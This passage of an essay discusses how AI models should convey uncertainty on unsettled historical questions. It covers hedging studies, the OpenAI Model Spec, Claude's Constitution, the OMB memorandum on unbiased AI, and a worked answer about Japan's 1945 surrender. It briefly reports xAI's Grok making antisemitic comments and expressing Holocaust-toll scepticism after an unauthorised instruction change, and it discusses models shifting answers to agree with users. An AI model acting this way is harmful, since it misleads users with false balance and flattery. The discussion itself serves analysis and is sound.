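Readers respond to hedges, but the wording matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted them less, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

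When nobody can settle a question, impersonal wording is more accurate than "I'm not sure", which suggests that a better-informed source might know. If the surviving evidence doesn't show the answer, a model should probably say so explicitly and add that looking further is unlikely to help.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models' answers are. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, while wording that reflected the model's internal confidence brought people's trust closer to the right level. A long, careful answer about an unsettled question may therefore leave readers too sure of whichever conclusion it mentions, so the model should state the uncertainty near the beginning.

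All these experiments needed questions with known answers. They can show whether a hedge changes how much people rely on a model, but not whether it leaves them with the right amount of doubt about 1914.

### What developers tell their models to do

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, lists historical counterfactuals among the questions that may have no definitive answer because of "the nature of the world" (OpenAI, 2025). Under the Spec, a model should express its uncertainty in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. It may give rounded figures and ranges. In one example, about how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is not.

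On disputed topics, the Spec asks for the strongest arguments for each position, with attention divided according to how widely each is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they would have over the cause of ulcers, and the Spec doesn't rank them. It also warns against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view, and against refusing to discuss a subject because it is controversial.

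The same edition ranks five outcomes, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. A developer who wanted to use this ranking as a reward would have to choose numbers, and the choice matters a great deal. Here are two sets that both respect the order:

| Outcome | Evenly spaced | Heavier penalty for confident errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confident and right | 4 | 10 |
| Hedged and right | 3 | 9 |
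| No answer | 2 | 4 |
| Hedged and wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | −9 |

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. With evenly spaced rewards, a confident answer earns 4p on average, a hedged answer earns 1 + 2p, and no answer earns 2. A confident answer is best when p is above 50% and no answer is best when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. With the heavier penalty, a confident answer earns 19p − 9 on average and a hedged one earns 9p. A confident answer is then best only when p is above 90%, and hedging is best between about 44% and 90%.

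A grader can't apply either set of rewards directly to a question whose answer nobody can check. But the grader could still reward a model for saying confidently that the evidence fits both explanations, if the evidence does fit both.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, removes outdated guidance for older models, and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention any change to the rules on disputed topics. The clearer guidance on premises should help with questions like "Why did Constantine fake his conversion?", which takes a disputed claim for granted.

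Anthropic takes a similar approach but emphasises the model's own judgement more. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model, Claude, to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice". It also counts selective emphasis as deception, even when every sentence is true. Claude should be wary of promoting its own views and should offer balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, although a business can turn that default off for uses such as debate practice.

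These documents describe goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, not a claim about how its models already behave, and Anthropic acknowledges on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI has tested its models against the text-based parts of the Spec, but cautions that the prompts are few for such a broad document and give only a "low-resolution view".

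Even agreeing on what counts as following such rules can be hard. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that three leading models agreed only moderately when judging whether answers complied with a specification, partly because they interpreted its principles and wording differently. Words like "balanced" and "relevant" can easily be read in different ways. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report regularly on every behaviour their specifications cover, using tests before release and monitoring afterwards. It gives the example of xAI's model Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its instructions.

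### What the US government asks of models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, followed it on 11 December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to write two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking", into new contracts for language models. Truth-seeking includes historical accuracy and requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

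This wording fits most disputes about the past, but not all. Readers of *The Turn of the Screw*, for example, have the complete text, and they can disagree about the ghosts even if the text doesn't contradict itself. The memorandum does mention information "subject to individual interpretation" elsewhere, in a list of things agencies may ask vendors about.

Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

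- the policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, system or data
- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If its planned use requires it, an agency can also request the model's standing instructions for responding when information is incomplete or contradictory, details of training that affected factual accuracy, and test scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

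Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages their operators to follow it where feasible. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* describes the guidance as closer to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than to the political executive order behind it.

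The most detailed criticism concerns enforcement. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memorandum relies on vendors' own test results, although an earlier OMB memorandum required independent evaluation of AI systems. The newer memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, and user complaints go to the vendor. Agencies must change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers already had contracts.

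Hickok also overstates the case in arguing that language models have no way to determine what is factual because they only reflect patterns in their training data. An AI model found the origin of the NIST seeds by working out a calculation that anyone could repeat, even though the story in circulation was wrong. But how an agency would judge accuracy is a good question. The memorandum doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable, and a purchaser could treat an inconvenient consensus as "contradictory" by finding one source that disagrees.

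One of her examples shows why that matters. A coalition that included her own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained to OMB that Grok had expressed scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. Someone could mistake that scepticism for acknowledging uncertainty, but it was false balance. An agency checking compliance would therefore have to test models on settled questions as well as open ones.

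### Would Japan have surrendered in 1945 without the atomic bombs?

Here is an overconfident answer:

> No, the atomic bombs forced Japan to surrender. Without them, the Americans would have had to invade, and a million people would have died.

If a model answers that Japan would not have surrendered without the atomic bombs, and that an invasion would have caused a million deaths, it states what would have happened as if someone had observed it. The answer also leaves out the Soviet Union, which attacked Japan in the same week as the bombings, and the wide range of estimates of how many people an invasion would have killed. A confident answer that Japan would have surrendered anyway would be no better. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered without the bombs, "certainly prior to 31 December 1945", even if the Soviet Union had stayed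 out of the war. The historian Robert Newman later argued that the survey's own interviews with Japanese officials didn't support this.

An evasive answer might look like this:

> This is a complex and controversial question. Some historians believe that the bombs were necessary, while others disagree. We can never know what would have happened, so it depends on your perspective.

Only the last clause of this answer is false, because a reader's perspective has no effect on what Japan's leaders would have done. But with a few words changed, the whole answer would fit almost any historical dispute, since it leaves out what happened, who disagrees and why.

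A good answer takes more space:

> The evidence can't settle whether Japan, without the atomic bombs, would have surrendered before the American invasion planned for 1 November 1945. Japan was losing badly and would almost certainly have had to give up eventually. In July, its foreign minister was asking the Soviet Union to help negotiate an end to the war, but he ruled out unconditional surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria, and the United States bombed Nagasaki. Japan's six top leaders were still split three to three over terms that day. That night the emperor sided with those who would surrender if he could keep his throne. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to bring about that decision, while Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give the bombs more weight. The shocks came so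 close together that the surviving records don't clearly separate their effects. A reliable private record of the emperor's thinking that week could change the picture. If the United States had not used the atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union had still attacked and the naval blockade and ordinary bombing had continued, I think Japan would probably have surrendered by the end of 1945. I have low confidence in that, and no view on whether the surrender would have come before 1 November. If the Soviet Union had also stayed out, I would be less sure still.

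The answer begins with the uncertainty, so that a reader who stops after one paragraph still gets the main point. It then limits that uncertainty, because hardly anyone thinks Japan could have fought on indefinitely. Naming a date also makes the question clearer. Two people who argue about whether Japan "would have surrendered" may disagree only because one is thinking of October and the other of the following spring.

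The second paragraph contains only events that historians can document. It keeps them separate from the counterfactual, as with the claims about Constantine, so that readers can check them. It includes the split among the leaders because that split is some of the best evidence that surrender was not inevitable, even after Hiroshima.

The third paragraph names historians and explains that they disagree about how much each shock contributed. It leaves out which view is more common, since that would require a survey of specialists. A longer answer could add that both sides can quote the emperor. In his broadcast to the public on 15 August, he mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb", but in his message to the armed forces two days later, he cited the Soviet attack and left out the bomb. He had reasons to tell each audience what would persuade it, so neither message is strong evidence of his own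 motives.

A model that says what could change the answer shows that the uncertainty has a cause, but it shouldn't suggest that the missing evidence will turn up. For example, Japanese officials burned many records in August 1945, before the occupation began, and even a private diary might not show what the emperor would have done in a week without the bombs.

The last paragraph is conditional because imagining the war without the bombs leaves other things undecided, above all whether the Soviet Union would still have attacked. It uses "probably" and "low" confidence instead of a percentage. The answer leaves out whether the bombings were justified, which depends partly on what the alternatives were but also on moral questions about killing civilians. A user who wants to discuss that can ask.

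### Should the model give its own leaning?

Honesty is one reason for a model to state its leaning on a question that the evidence cannot settle. A model that nearly always gives the same answer when researchers ask it repeatedly, but tells users it has no view, is hiding something they might want to know. An unstated leaning can also affect an answer, for example through which historian the model quotes last, and readers can allow for it more easily if the model states it.

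Avoiding all influence on readers isn't a sensible goal either. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* points out that a system that could never change a user's mind would have to avoid repeating good arguments, wherever the facts led. It distinguishes persuading people with better arguments from manipulating them, for example by leaving out key information. The good answer about Japan gives the evidence both for and against its leaning, so it should not count as manipulation.

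One argument against a model saying which answer it leans toward is that nobody will ever be able to correct the leaning, whereas an election result soon shows whether a forecast was wrong. The leaning might also reflect only how often web pages repeat a view.

Scale makes this worse because a popular model gives similar answers to millions of people, while a historian with a mistaken opinion is only one voice among many. Anthropic's constitution raises concern about the "homogenization of views" that could result. Historians use models too, and if many of them relied on the same one, their errors would become more correlated. Their growing agreement could then look like progress while being weaker evidence.

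These objections are strong enough that a model shouldn't volunteer a leaning on every unsettled question, but they don't justify refusing to give one when someone asks. A leaning does the least harm when the model presents the evidence first and states the conditions the leaning depends on. The leaning should also stay the same when the question is reworded. If a model thinks Japan would probably have surrendered by December, it should reject the claim that Japan would probably have fought on into 1946, even when the user seems to want agreement. If its view changes with the wording, it should say that it has no reliable leaning.
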